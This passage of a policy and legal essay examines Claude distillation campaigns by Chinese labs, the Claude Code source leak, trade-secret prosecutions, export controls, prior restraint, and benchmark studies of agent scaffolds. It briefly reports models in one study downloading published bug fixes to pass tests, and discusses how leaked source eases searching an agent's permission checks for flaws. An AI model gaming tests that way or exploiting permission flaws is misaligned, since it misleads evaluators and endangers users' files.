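The accounts averaged only about 700 exchanges each, so many may have looked like ordinary customers. Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China, so the companies used services that resell it. One such service ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and replaced those that Anthropic closed. DeepSeek prompted Claude to write out the reasoning behind finished answers, which produced examples for teaching another model to reason. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

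These figures come from Anthropic, which has an interest in presenting distillation as a threat and used the same post to argue for export controls on chips. Anthropic explained in some detail how it traced the accounts, but the number of exchanges doesn't measure how much a competitor's model improved. DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges would be a small part of a large model's training data. MiniMax's 13 million seem more significant, particularly as Anthropic says it detected them before MiniMax released the model it was training.

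Distillation also gives a competitor less than a leak would. The new model learns only from the answers its developer collects, and the developer still has to pay for training. But the new model doesn't automatically inherit the original's safeguards, and its developer can publish the weights. Anthropic warns that abilities copied this way could then spread beyond any government's control.

### Legal claims against distillation

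Anthropic's post accused the three companies of breaking its terms of service and regional restrictions, though Fortune (2026) reported the accusation as one of violating "corporate law". Anthropic would have a weak copyright claim over answers that no human at the company wrote.

A contract claim looks more promising. Anthropic's terms forbid customers from using Claude to develop competing models, and someone who opens an account under a false name to evade a ban can hardly deny knowing that there were rules. But Anthropic would have to show who accepted the terms. If a reseller opened the accounts, a Chinese laboratory might say that it never agreed to them. Henderson and Lemley give the example of a competitor that trains on a model's answers after a user posts them online. That competitor is not bound by the terms.

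A court might also refuse to enforce a term that mainly prevents competition. If the AI company sues for infringement, the defendant can argue copyright misuse. In *Lasercomb v. Reynolds* (1990), an appeals court refused to enforce a software copyright because the licence barred customers from writing competing software for 99 years. If the company sues for breach of contract, the defendant may be able to rely on antitrust law. Even if Anthropic won, collecting damages from a company in China would be hard.

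Trade secret law depends less on agreement. According to *Understanding AI Distillation In The Trade Secret Context* (Tishler, 2026), weights easily qualify as trade secrets while they remain confidential. It is less certain that querying the model misappropriates them. A distiller would say that it reverse engineered a product by buying access and studying how it behaved. An AI company would reply that it deliberately kept the weights on its own servers and sold only limited access.

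Tishler knew of no published decision on this question, but *Compulife v. Newman* addresses a similar one. Compulife ran a public website that gave life insurance quotes, and a competitor's bot collected more than 43 million of them in four days. In 2020, the Eleventh Circuit held that this could be misappropriation even though anyone could look up a single quote. The judges compared the bot's scraping to aerial photography of a secret visible only from above. Four years later, the same court upheld a finding that the defendants had misappropriated Compulife's trade secrets.

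Tishler thinks that a court could easily apply this reasoning to distillation. But the bot in the Compulife case copied a large part of an existing database of quotes, whereas Claude produces a new answer to each question, and even 16 million answers do not reveal its weights. An AI company would have to persuade a court that the model's abilities are themselves a secret, although it sells the public access to them. Its case would be stronger if the distiller had extracted something that the company normally hides, such as Claude's internal reasoning.

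Distillation would also be hard to prove, because companies query competitors' models to check their own, and the records can look much the same. In 2026, under cross-examination in his lawsuit against OpenAI, Elon Musk admitted that xAI had "partly" distilled OpenAI's models, but said that using other AIs to validate one's own was standard practice. That admission would give OpenAI better evidence for a claim against xAI than xAI had when it accused OpenAI of taking its secrets.

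These claims weaken further once a distilled model is public. Tishler imagines a startup that builds a product on an open-weight model without knowing that its developer had distilled it illegally. The startup would be liable for using a trade secret only if it knew or had reason to know where the secret came from, and it is unclear how much checking the law requires. Anthropic has publicly accused three companies of distilling Claude, so a business that uses their models can no longer claim it had no warning, but it could still argue that Anthropic has never proved the accusation in court or shown which abilities came from Claude.

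## Criminal law, export controls and bans on publication

A lawsuit is of little use against someone who has no money or lives beyond the reach of American courts. The government can imprison people, block exports, cut foreign companies off from American investors and, very rarely, stop a publication in advance.

### The prosecution of Linwei Ding

The Economic Espionage Act of 1996 created two federal crimes. Both cover stealing, copying, downloading or sending a trade secret without authorisation, or knowingly receiving a stolen one. Section 1831, on economic espionage, applies when a person intends or knows that the theft will benefit a foreign government or someone acting for it, and carries up to 15 years in prison. Section 1832, on theft of trade secrets, does not require a foreign beneficiary and carries up to 10 years. Prosecutors must instead prove that the accused intended someone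 other than the owner to benefit economically, and intended or knew that the theft would harm the owner.

The theft offence originally covered only secrets related to products that a company sold or meant to sell. Congress widened it in 2012 after an appeals court interpreted the wording this narrowly, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Stealing Trade Secrets and Economic Espionage* (2024). The offence now also covers services, so it protects a model that never leaves its developer's servers.

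Linwei Ding, a software engineer at Google, copied more than 2,000 pages of confidential material to his personal cloud account between May 2022 and April 2023. The pages described Google's AI chips and the software that joins thousands of chips into one machine for training models. While still at Google, Ding discussed becoming chief technology officer of a Chinese start-up and then founded his own company in China. He told investors that he could build an AI supercomputer by copying and modifying Google's technology, according to the Justice Department's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*.

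In January 2026, a jury in San Francisco convicted Ding on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of trade secret theft. Judge Vince Chhabria threw out the espionage convictions on 20 August, finding too little evidence that Ding intended or knew that he would benefit China's government. Prosecutors had relied partly on Ding's application to a government talent programme in Shanghai, in which he promised to help China catch up in computing power. The theft convictions stand, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). The judge called the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*.

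The Next Web's *Ex-Google engineer’s espionage convictions overturned, theft convictions stand* reports that prosecutors failed to prove that Ding was working for China. But under the statute, proving that he knew the Chinese government would benefit is enough. Benefit to a Chinese company alone does not meet that standard, so a prosecutor who can show only a commercial buyer has to rely on the lesser crime of theft.

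On 1 September, Chhabria sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison. Ding must also pay nearly $190,000 in restitution and a $2,500 fine (Miller, 2026, *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*). He is appealing, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*. A prison term of this length might deter an engineer with a good career, but it is unlikely to deter anyone hoping to buy what the engineer takes.

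On 19 October, the State Department imposed sanctions on Ding's company and on MiraclePlus, a Chinese investment firm, along with three of MiraclePlus's affiliates. China Money Network's *US Sanctions Five Chinese Entities Involved in Theft of Google Trade Secrets* (2026) reports that Americans may no longer invest in them or buy significant amounts of their shares or bonds. Private owners can't impose such a penalty. It doesn't depend on a Chinese court, but it hurts only companies that want American investment.

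### People who download what a company published

Most people who obtained the leaked Claude Code source did nothing that the Economic Espionage Act covers. Theft of a trade secret normally requires that the information still be a trade secret, and the leaked source probably stopped being one within hours. Prosecutors also can't rely on the rule about secrets learned by accident or mistake, because it is part of the definition of misappropriation for civil lawsuits.

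Proving intent is a further obstacle to prosecution. A programmer who reads the files out of curiosity does not intend to take Anthropic's property for anyone's profit, and the Congressional Research Service thinks the intent requirements protect people who acquire a secret innocently. Someone who gives copies away may not intend to benefit anyone economically, though a prosecutor could point to the competitors who would use them. The strongest case would be against a company that copied the code in the first hour, knowing it was secret, and built a product on it.

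The nearest precedent is the prosecution of William Genovese over leaked Windows source code, which Rowe describes. Genovese advertised the code on his website on 12 February 2004, the day Microsoft discovered the leak. An investigator working for Microsoft bought a copy for twenty dollars, and an undercover agent bought another in July. Genovese argued that he could not have known the code was still secret because he had found it on the internet. Pauley, in *Memorandum and Order*, replied that Genovese's advertisement had called the code "jacked" and told readers they would have to look hard to find it elsewhere. Genovese pleaded guilty in August 2005 (Justice Department, *Connecticut Man Pleads Guilty in U.S. Court*, 2005), and the judge sentenced him to 24 months in prison (Justice Department, *Hacker Sentenced to 24 Months in Federal Prison*, 2006).

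Genovese's sentence was twice as long as Ding's, even though he had not stolen the code and had sold it for very little money. He also had an earlier conviction for breaking into people's computers. The case shows that someone who finds leaked code can go to prison for selling it. But people who reposted Claude Code asked for no money, and Anthropic had said publicly that there had been no security breach.

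Computer intrusion law fits even less well. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act makes it a crime to obtain information by accessing a computer without authorisation or by exceeding one's authorised access. Whoever broke into NovelAI's repositories and took its image model probably committed this crime. But people who installed version 2.1.88 got it from a public registry that Anthropic had chosen and that requires no password. In 2022, the Ninth Circuit concluded in *hiQ v. LinkedIn* that collecting data from web pages open to everyone probably isn't access without authorisation.

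Some doubt remains about whether downloading the zip archive that the source map reportedly pointed to was a crime, because Anthropic had never advertised the archive's address. In 2010, Andrew Auernheimer and a friend collected about 114,000 email addresses from an AT&T server by guessing the addresses of web pages that had no password protection. A jury convicted Auernheimer, but an appeals court overturned the verdict in 2014 because prosecutors had tried him in the wrong state. The court did not decide whether guessing the web addresses was a crime.

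These statutes also leave a gap that matters more for model weights. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court overturned the conviction of a police sergeant who had taken money to look up a licence plate, holding that because he was entitled to use the database, using it for a forbidden purpose was not computer intrusion. Suppose an engineer whose job includes handling a model's weights copies them and posts them for free because she believes everyone should have them. Under *Van Buren*, she may not have exceeded her access. Neither section of the Economic Espionage Act clearly applies either, because she intended no economic benefit and no foreign government was involved. Prosecutors might try wire fraud, or argue that she knew companies would profit from the release, but the law is much clearer when an engineer sells the weights to a rival.

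England has no general crime of stealing a trade secret. In 1978, a court held that a student who obtained an exam paper in advance had not stolen the information on it, because information is not property that can be stolen. The National Security Act 2023 made it a crime to obtain or disclose trade secrets for a foreign power, with a maximum sentence of 14 years in prison. British prosecutors therefore face the same problem that defeated the espionage charges against Ding.

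### Export controls

Export controls apply even before a leak occurs. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) keeps a list of sensitive technologies, and a company needs a licence to send them to certain countries. Showing controlled source code to a foreign engineer in the United States can also count as an export.

BIS added model weights to the list in January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, through what became known as the AI Diffusion Rule. According to GAO, Congress's auditing agency, the rule required a licence to export advanced chips and the weights of the most advanced models. In its official summary, BIS limits the new control to "certain advanced closed-weight dual-use AI models", meaning models with both civilian and military uses whose developers have not published the weights.

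The main threshold was 10^26 computing operations in training. According to the law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, open-weight models were exempt even above that threshold, as were closed models less powerful than the best open ones. A licence exception let companies based in the United States and some allied countries export closed weights to most destinations. BIS also set security conditions for storing the most advanced weights abroad.

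These exemptions made sense because restricting a model does little good when anyone can download a stronger one. They also meant that a foreign developer could narrow the control by publishing a better model, even if the US government objected.

The rule never took full effect. On 13 May 2025, two days before most companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it would withdraw the rule. The official in charge told enforcement staff to ignore it, including the control on weights (4E091) (Akin Gump's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance*). The announcement didn't itself repeal the regulation, and the law firm Pillsbury said companies were left to judge the risk for themselves. It is unclear whether BIS has since formally repealed the weights control. In practice, a developer sending closed weights abroad faces only the general rules, such as those on embargoed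 countries and blacklisted recipients.

Newer controls concentrate on hardware. In November, BIS (2026) announced a rule on remote access to advanced chips, in force since 19 November. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a company now needs a licence for advanced chips in a data centre that supplies "significant" computing power to companies based in China or other arms-embargoed countries. This could limit the use of a leaked model too large for ordinary computers. Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that export controls can still work after a developer publishes weights, but only at the right chokepoints. Data centres are an obvious candidate for large models, but controlling them would not contain a scaffold, which runs on a laptop.

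American export rules generally do not apply to published information. Software counts as published once it is available to the public without restrictions on sharing it further, and posting it on an open website is enough. Anthropic could argue that it restricted sharing of Claude Code by reserving all rights. This argument would fail under the EU's export rules, which state that copyright does not prevent software from being in the public domain. American officials would have little reason to accept the argument, since an ordinary coding tool needs no export licence for most countries anyway.

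Stolen weights would be a harder case. If a control like the one of January 2025 were in force, the thief's upload to a public website could be an illegal export. People who downloaded the file later would argue that it was now published and therefore exempt. The government might answer that a thief can't publish something on its owner's behalf, but by then the file would already be on computers in dozens of countries.

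### When the government has tried to stop publication

A stricter rule could forbid publication, but American courts presume that such an order, called a prior restraint, violates the First Amendment. In 1971, the Supreme Court refused to stop newspapers from printing the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War.

The government had more success at first in *United States v. Progressive* (1979). Howard Morland, a journalist, had worked out the basic design of the hydrogen bomb from unclassified reading, interviews and visits to weapons plants. *The Progressive*, a small political magazine, planned to print his article. The Atomic Energy Act treats such information as secret as soon as anyone has it, even if no official ever wrote it down. Judge Robert Warren issued an injunction in March 1979, fearing that a mistake "could pave the way for thermonuclear annihilation for us all".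 In September, while the magazine's appeal was pending, a newspaper in Madison, Wisconsin, printed a letter containing much of the same information. The government dropped the case, and the article appeared in November.

The injunction lasted about six months, so the case supports the idea that a court can delay publication when the danger is extreme. It is a weak precedent because no appeals court reviewed it. It also concerned a single manuscript, held by a publisher with a known address who obeyed the order.

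In the 1990s, the US government treated encryption software as a weapon under its export rules. Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, wanted to publish an encryption program he had written, and officials told him he needed a licence. A Ninth Circuit panel ruled for him in 1999, holding that source code is speech because programmers use it to explain ideas, and that the licensing system was an unlawful prior restraint. The panel's opinion is not binding, because the court withdrew it so that it could rehear the case. The government relaxed its rules in January 2000, before the rehearing took place.

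Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, wanted to post encryption programs on his course website. Export rules let him export a printed book containing the code but not the same code in electronic form. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), the Sixth Circuit held that source code is speech, but said the government has more freedom to regulate it because of what it makes computers do. The government must show that a restriction serves an important interest unrelated to suppressing ideas and burdens no more speech than necessary. The court sent the case back without deciding whether the encryption rules passed that test.

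Other courts have used the same distinction to uphold restrictions. A federal appeals court upheld an order against a magazine that had posted DeCSS, the DVD program, because the order targeted what the program did. Whyte (2002), in *United States v. Elcom Ltd*, refused on similar grounds to dismiss the prosecution of a Russian company that sold a program that removed copy protection from electronic books. A jury later acquitted the company.

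*Bartnicki v. Vopper* (2001) concerned people who pass on information that somebody else obtained illegally. An unknown person recorded a mobile phone call between two teachers' union officials and left the tape in a local opponent's letterbox. The opponent gave it to Frederick Vopper, a radio presenter, who broadcast it. The Supreme Court held that the First Amendment protected the broadcast because Vopper had no part in the interception and the call concerned a public dispute. The Court expressly left open whether the same applies to trade secrets. A reporter who quotes leaked code to show that Anthropic misled its users would have a strong argument under *Bartnicki*, but someone who uploads all 512,000 lines would not, because readers don't need the full code to follow the public debate.

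The cases about printable guns are the closest parallel to a dispute over model weights. Defense Distributed, a Texas group founded by Cody Wilson, posted files for a plastic pistol in May 2013. People downloaded them about 100,000 times in two days before the State Department demanded their removal under its arms export rules. The group complied, but copies stayed on file-sharing networks. The group sued in 2015, and the Fifth Circuit refused to suspend the rules during the case. The court put national security first for the time being, without deciding whether the files were protected speech.

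The government reversed its position in 2018 and agreed to let the group publish. Several states sued, and a judge in Seattle blocked the agreement. Responsibility for most of these files eventually passed to the Commerce Department. Its export rules exclude published information, but the department wrote an exception for files that are ready for a 3D printer. Posting one online can now require a licence, even if the same file is already on other websites. The department could write a similar exception for model weights, and opponents would challenge it in court with the same arguments.

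European judges do not presume that prior restraints are unlawful, but they too ask whether an order can still achieve anything. In 1991, the European Court of Human Rights accepted the injunctions Britain had initially imposed on newspapers over the *Spycatcher* memoirs, but ruled that keeping them in place after the book had gone on sale in the United States violated freedom of expression.

### A ban on possessing listed weights

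Suppose Congress let an agency list the weights of particular models and made it a crime to knowingly possess, host or distribute them without a permit. No American bill or order from 2026 appears to propose this. Senator Josh Hawley came fairly close in January 2025 with a bill to ban the import of AI technology developed in China, which critics said could make downloading a DeepSeek model a crime. It has not become law. New Jersey has made it a crime since 2018 to distribute printable gun files to people without a manufacturer's licence. Unlike that law, a ban on listed weights would have to define what it covers by a few billion numbers.

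The agency could list exact files. A website can automatically compute a short fingerprint of every upload and compare it with the list, which takes little computing. But changing a single weight changes the fingerprint without changing how the model behaves, so the statute would have to cover models derived from a listed one. It is hard to prove the origin of merged models, such as those descended from NovelAI's. Listing models by what they can do would avoid that problem, but a host would have to run and test every uploaded model.

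Congress would also need to say who may keep a copy. Safety researchers would want permits, and people who had downloaded the file before the agency listed it would need time to delete it. Hosts could be liable only if they knew what they were storing. In 1959, the Supreme Court overturned a bookseller's conviction for stocking an obscene book because the law did not require proof that he knew what was in it. A host that received an official notice about a specific file could no longer claim ignorance. It also could not rely on section 230, the American law that protects websites from many lawsuits over their users' posts, because that law does not cover federal crimes.

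Opponents would argue that the statute punishes people for having information. The Supreme Court held in 1969 that a state could not punish a man for keeping obscene films at home. It has since allowed bans on private possession mainly for images of child sexual abuse, where each copy continues a harm to a real child. Researchers also publish weights so that others can examine how a model works, much as Bernstein published his program. If judges thought the ban targeted the files' content, the government would have to meet the strictest constitutional test.

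The government would reply that almost nobody reads weights, that people copy them to run a model, and that Congress would be regulating the ability to run it, as with the e-book program in *Elcom*. This reply is stronger for weights than for source code, but incomplete, because some researchers study weights to find out what a model has learned. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers it unclear whether weights are speech and recommends that any licensing system include First Amendment protections regardless. Those could include a deadline for the agency's decision, a quick appeal to a judge and a requirement that the government prove the danger.

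Even under the more lenient test from *Junger*, the outcome would depend on timing. A ban on a model that helps people make biological weapons would have a fair chance in court if it were issued while few copies existed and no published model could do the same. If an open-weight model had caught up a year later, the government might have to explain what the ban still prevented. Large hosts and cloud companies would probably obey in either case. A person with the file on a disk at home would be at little risk unless the police had another reason to search the disk.

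A list that included agent scaffolds would be much harder to defend. Claude Code's source is readable TypeScript with prompts in English, so it looks far more like Bernstein's program than a file of weights. Most of its uses, such as fixing a failing test, are harmless. The agency would also have to justify banning half a million lines of code when a working scaffold needs about a hundred.

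## What a leaked scaffold gives its holder

The case for restricting leaked scaffolds depends on how much they add to a model that people can already use. Researchers estimate this by running one model in several scaffolds on the same tasks. The differences they find range from almost zero to nearly 50 percentage points. Many of these comparisons use SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real bugs from open-source projects, in which an agent solves a task if its fix passes the project's tests. SWE-bench Pro is a later benchmark with longer tasks.

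### Evidence for large differences

Zhang, Xu and colleagues argue in *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) that the scaffold often matters more than the model, at least for long tasks and models of similar strength. In one comparison they collected, Claude Opus 4.5 solved 45.9 per cent of SWE-bench Pro in a standard scaffold and 55.4 per cent in Claude Code. In another, OpenAI's o4-mini scored nearly 48 points higher with one scaffold than with a different one.

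They also tested three models in three scaffolds on 100 tasks, running each combination twice. Moving from the simplest scaffold to the fullest raised scores by 8.5 to 13 points, while switching models changed them by only 2.5 to 5. The design favoured this result, because the models already had similar scores and the simplest scaffold neither retried failed tool calls nor shortened long conversations.

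Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Finding the Right Fit*, tested five newer models in four scaffolds that work with any company's model. They also ran Claude in Claude Code and GPT in Codex. On 63 hard command-line tasks from Terminal-Bench 4, the better model depended on the scaffold:

| Scaffold | Claude Opus 5 | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| OpenHands | 57.1% | 49.2% |
| DeepSeek Harness | 34.9% | 52.4% |
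| Pi | 30.2% | 60.3% |
| openJiuwen | 41.3% | 54.0% |
| The developer's own | 49.2% | 55.6% |

### Evidence for small differences

Li and colleagues counted only one run of each combination, but scores vary between runs because models don't always answer the same way. Liu and Han therefore compared changes of scaffold with reruns in *What Does a Harness Buy?* (2026). They ran seven models in Claude Code, Mini-SWE-Agent and OpenCode, a popular open-source scaffold. On the 45 hardest tasks in SWE-bench Verified, changing the scaffold typically changed the outcome of 13 per cent of tasks, the same share as rerunning the same scaffold. Changing the model changed the outcome of 26 per cent.

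Claude Code has half a million lines of code and Mini-SWE-Agent has about 100, but their average success rates on the easier tasks across four models differed by only 0.2 points. With Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Code led by about 2 points on the easier tasks, which could have been chance. With the same model, Claude Code solved 36 or 37 of the 45 hardest tasks, Mini-SWE-Agent solved 37 and OpenCode solved 38.

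Liu and Han also tested a year-old release of Claude Code with Claude Opus 5, and it came within one task of the current version on the hardest set. A competitor that copied version 2.1.88 in March would probably not have fallen far behind by autumn, but it would also have gained little over Mini-SWE-Agent.

Scaffolds can differ much more in cost than in success. With the model GLM-5.3-Flash, the most expensive scaffold cost three to four times as much to run as the cheapest, but with Claude Opus 5.5 the gap was only 8 per cent. One reason is that Claude Code sends about 16,600 tokens (pieces of text) of instructions and tool descriptions at every step, compared with 800 for Mini-SWE-Agent. *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* reports differences of up to 40-fold in tokens per solved task, but of only 0 to 8 points in success.

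More engineering doesn't reliably help either. Ben Sghaier, Li and colleagues (*Don't Blame the Large Language Model*, 2026) ran 35 successive releases of the scaffold Qwen Code with the same model. The share of tasks solved stayed around 30 per cent with no significant trend, while average use rose from about 391,000 tokens per task in the first nine releases to 668,000 in the latest. METR, an organisation that measures AI abilities, compared Claude Code and Codex with its own default scaffolds and found no significant difference in the length of tasks the models could manage (*Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex*, 2026).

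Dan, Da and colleagues (2026) report the smallest figure for the scaffold's effect in *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, a repaired version of SWE-bench Pro. They ran three open-weight models in three scaffolds on 642 tasks and calculated how much of the variance in outcomes each factor explained. The task explained 32 per cent, the model 2.7 per cent and the scaffold 0.3 per cent. Nearly all the rest was variation between runs of the same task.

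### Why the studies disagree

In Dan and colleagues' data, the 0.3 per cent figure corresponds to a gap of about 3 points between the best and worst scaffolds, averaged over the three models. The percentage is small because individual pass-or-fail outcomes vary so much. Suppose one scaffold solves 45 per cent of tasks and another solves 55 per cent. Each is 5 points from the average, so the variance between them is 0.05², or 0.0025. A single pass-or-fail outcome with even odds has a variance of 0.5 × 0.5, or 0.25. The scaffold therefore explains only 1 per cent of the variance, although most users would care about a 10-point difference. Zhang and colleagues compared variances in average scores instead, which removes most of the effect of task difficulty and luck, so the scaffold's share looks much larger.

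How much a scaffold helps also depends on the strength of the model. The two stronger models that Dan and colleagues tested solved 96 to 98 per cent of tasks in every scaffold, so a better scaffold had almost nothing left to improve. The weaker Inkling solved 84 to 92 per cent, depending on the scaffold. *Harness-Bench* (Yao, Tan and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models with seven scaffolds on 274 general work tasks, and also found that stronger models' scores generally varied less across scaffolds. Average scores varied by 5 to 9.5 points for nine of the models, but by 39 points for Qwen3.8-27B, the weakest on average. The share of tasks that the strongest model completed in full still varied by 9 points.

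Some of the largest differences in score come from how well researchers connected a scaffold to the test. Liu and Han cite a study in which one scaffold scored 19.1 per cent with a minimal connection to the benchmark and 73.4 per cent with a full one. A single design choice can also stall many runs. Pi lets a command run indefinitely unless the model sets a time limit, and Li and colleagues found 34 runs on two benchmarks that had stalled this way. GPT-6 Astra often set its own limits, which helps explain why it did well in Pi. A programmer could add a default time limit in a few lines of code, without needing a leaked scaffold.

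Small samples also make the results harder to interpret. Liu and Han estimate that a comparison on 45 tasks would detect a real difference of 13 points only about half the time. In Li and colleagues' table, OpenHands leads Claude Code by five tasks out of 63, which could be luck. Its lead of 17 tasks over Pi with the same model is much harder to attribute to luck.

Comparisons between scaffolds also depend on the tasks and test conditions. Terminal-Bench 4 left far more room for improvement than SWE-Bench Pro V2, so differences between scaffolds could show. Internet access can distort results too. In Liu and Han's early trials, DeepSeek and Qwen models downloaded the published fix in 71 per cent of attempts, so they discarded those runs and cut off access.

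These results suggest that a poor or unsuitable scaffold can waste much of a model's ability, but a sound one captures most of it on the coding tasks researchers usually test. If so, a leaked scaffold would greatly extend what people can do only if they didn't already have a sound one.

### Scaffolds that anyone can already use

According to Barbaste and colleagues, Mini-SWE-Agent's developers reported a score of more than 74 per cent on SWE-bench Verified in spring 2026, compared with 77.6 per cent for OpenHands, 72.7 per cent for Claude Code and 69.1 per cent for Codex. These scores can't be used to rank the scaffolds, because the developers used different models at different times. Liu and Han's controlled comparison is better evidence, and in it the small Mini-SWE-Agent scaffold also performed level with Claude Code. Barbaste and colleagues provide their own 90-line scaffold for readers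 to copy.

People who want more features can choose among several open-source products, including OpenCode, OpenHands and OpenAI's Codex. With Claude Opus 5, OpenHands came within 4 points of Claude Code on two of Li and colleagues' three benchmarks and scored higher on the third. Companies may publish less in future. Google, for example, has replaced its open-source Gemini CLI with a closed program for consumers. But anyone who has the older code may still use it under its licence.

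AI can also improve a scaffold automatically. Barbaste and colleagues describe a system that started with little more than a command line and revised its own tools and memory until it solved 71.9 per cent of SWE-bench Verified. A competitor may therefore be able to rediscover some of a secret scaffold's advantages by paying for enough experiments.

Running Claude Code with another company's model does not require the leaked source, either. Liu and Han ran the ordinary release with six models from other developers.

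This evidence is mostly about coding and other computer work that takes hours at most. A company might have a private scaffold that coordinates hundreds of agents for weeks and adds much more to what a model can do. These studies don't test a scaffold like that, and a leak of one could matter more than the leak of Claude Code did.

### Plans and engineering methods

The leak was more useful to competitors as a guide to Anthropic's unreleased features. DeepLearning.AI's *Inside Claude Code* gives the example of Kairos, an agent that would run continuously in the background. Its autoDream component would merge duplicate memories and remove contradictions. Anthropic had switched such features off in the published program. A rival could start building a similar feature before Anthropic released its own, but that advantage would shrink after the launch, and Anthropic might also change its plans.

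The source also shows how Anthropic solved practical problems, such as conversations that grow too long for the model. Claude Code first shortens old tool output, then writes a structured summary of the recent session, and finally compresses the whole conversation and adds back recently used files.

Liu and Han's results suggest that a competitor would gain little by copying this method. Mini-SWE-Agent lacks it, and with Qwen3.8-27B it ran out of context on 11 of the 45 hardest tasks, but the other two scaffolds failed most of those tasks too. A commercial product needs to handle long conversations without stopping, however, so copying the method could save a competitor some engineering time even if it hardly changed benchmark scores.

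### Does exposure help attackers or defenders?

Claude Code runs commands on programmers' computers, so a flaw in its permission checks could expose their files and passwords. An attacker who has the source code can search it for flaws without sending Anthropic any requests that might reveal the attempt. With AI agents, reading half a million lines also takes much less work. The attacker needs only one serious unfixed flaw, which may be in code that many customers are running.

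Much of the design was never secret, however. The *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) explains the differences between written instructions, permission rules, a sandbox (a barrier that the operating system enforces) and policies set by an employer. Security engineers have long followed Auguste Kerckhoffs's 1883 principle for military ciphers, that a system should stay secure even if the enemy knows everything about it except the key. A well-built sandbox meets that standard better than a check that works only while attackers don't know what it looks for. OpenAI publishes the source code of Codex, including its permission system and sandbox, so the company evidently does not rely on their secrecy.

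Researchers had also found flaws in Claude Code without this leak. According to *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026), the security company Check Point disclosed two vulnerabilities in February 2026 involving settings in untrusted code repositories. Anthropic fixed both in versions older than the one that leaked. Criminals could have found the same flaws, so the leak mainly reduced the work of looking for others.

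Exposure helps defenders by letting them check a company's security claims. Barbaste and colleagues found from the leaked source that Claude Code's sandbox was optional, that Codex and Gemini CLI had sandboxes for three operating systems, and that Pi deliberately had none. A company choosing a coding agent could use such a comparison. Independent researchers might also find and report a flaw before a criminal exploits it.

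An accidental leak helps defenders less than deliberate publication would. Copyright law may deter security firms, which are the most likely to report a flaw, from studying the files, but it is unlikely to deter criminals. Anthropic could reduce this problem by promising not to sue researchers who study the leaked code in good faith and report what they find.

The risk to users falls as Anthropic changes the exposed code and customers update, but any flaw in code Anthropic has not rewritten remains useful to attackers.

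The leak gives much less to someone who wants to use an agent to harm others. Permission checks mainly protect users from a model's mistakes and from malicious files. They do little to stop a user from hurting other people, because the user can approve a harmful command or choose a scaffold with fewer checks. According to the handbook, an employer's policy is the only one of the four controls that a user cannot switch off, and a criminal working alone has no such policy. Someone who misuses Claude still has to get past the model's refusals, and Anthropic can close the account.

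## Safety policies that depend on containment

Governments and AI companies worry much more about leaked model weights than about leaked scaffolds, and some of their safety policies work only if dangerous weights stay where they are. The case for relying on containment has five premises:

1. The code or weights give people abilities that they can't get elsewhere.
2. The developer can keep them from getting out.
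3. If they get out anyway, the law can slow their spread.
4. Somebody uses the time gained to reduce the danger.
5. The people whom the law doesn't slow are not the main danger.

With perfect security, nobody would need the last three.

### How long a model stays ahead

Containing Claude Code's scaffold would do little to limit access to its capabilities, because free scaffolds already do about as well on the coding tasks that researchers usually test. Containing the weights of a leading model would limit access, but only until someone publishes an open-weight model that is as good.

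Researchers usually measure this gap by finding when a closed model first reached an open model's test score. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, did this with an index of general ability. On 3 December, the best open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached the same score 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

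Other estimates focus on hacking, the ability that currently causes the most concern. The UK government's AI Security Institute published one in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, and the research group Epoch AI published another in Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. *Open-weight models* lists Epoch AI's earlier figures for general ability.

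| Estimate | Date | Ability | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | October 2025 | general | about 3 months |
| Epoch AI | May 2026 | general | 4 months |
| AISI | July 2026 | hacking | 4 to 7 months |
| Barry | October 2026 | hacking | 6 to 7 months |
| Raschka | December 2026 | general | about 3 months |

The most recent test, AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), fits this range. Kimi, whose weights Moonshot published in November, did about as well on three simulated networks as a closed model from June.

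Three to seven months is therefore a reasonable current estimate, but it may be too short. *How far behind are open models?* found a gap of 4 to 6 months on public benchmarks and 8 to 10 months on private ones, which are harder for developers to prepare for. Raschka also points out that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with unreleased models. A thief who took one of those models would gain a longer lead than these figures suggest.

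Strict containment can be worthwhile even if anyone can download an equal model half a year later, because models released a few months apart can differ greatly in ability. In July, CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI models, judged that the Chinese model GLM-5.2 probably had the strongest hacking abilities of any open-weight model at its release, but was still "significantly less capable" than the best closed American models.

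### Whether a developer can keep weights in

Anthropic exposed Claude Code's source twice in thirteen months, which raises doubts about its ability to protect anything else. Model weights are easier to protect from that kind of accident, though. A company has to put its scaffold on customers' computers, so one packaging mistake can publish the source. It can keep the weights on its own servers, and several hundred gigabytes would be hard to overlook in a software package.

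Theft is a greater risk. The speaker in *Security*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, said some model weights are still on researchers' own hardware and laptops, although companies increasingly keep them only in data centres.

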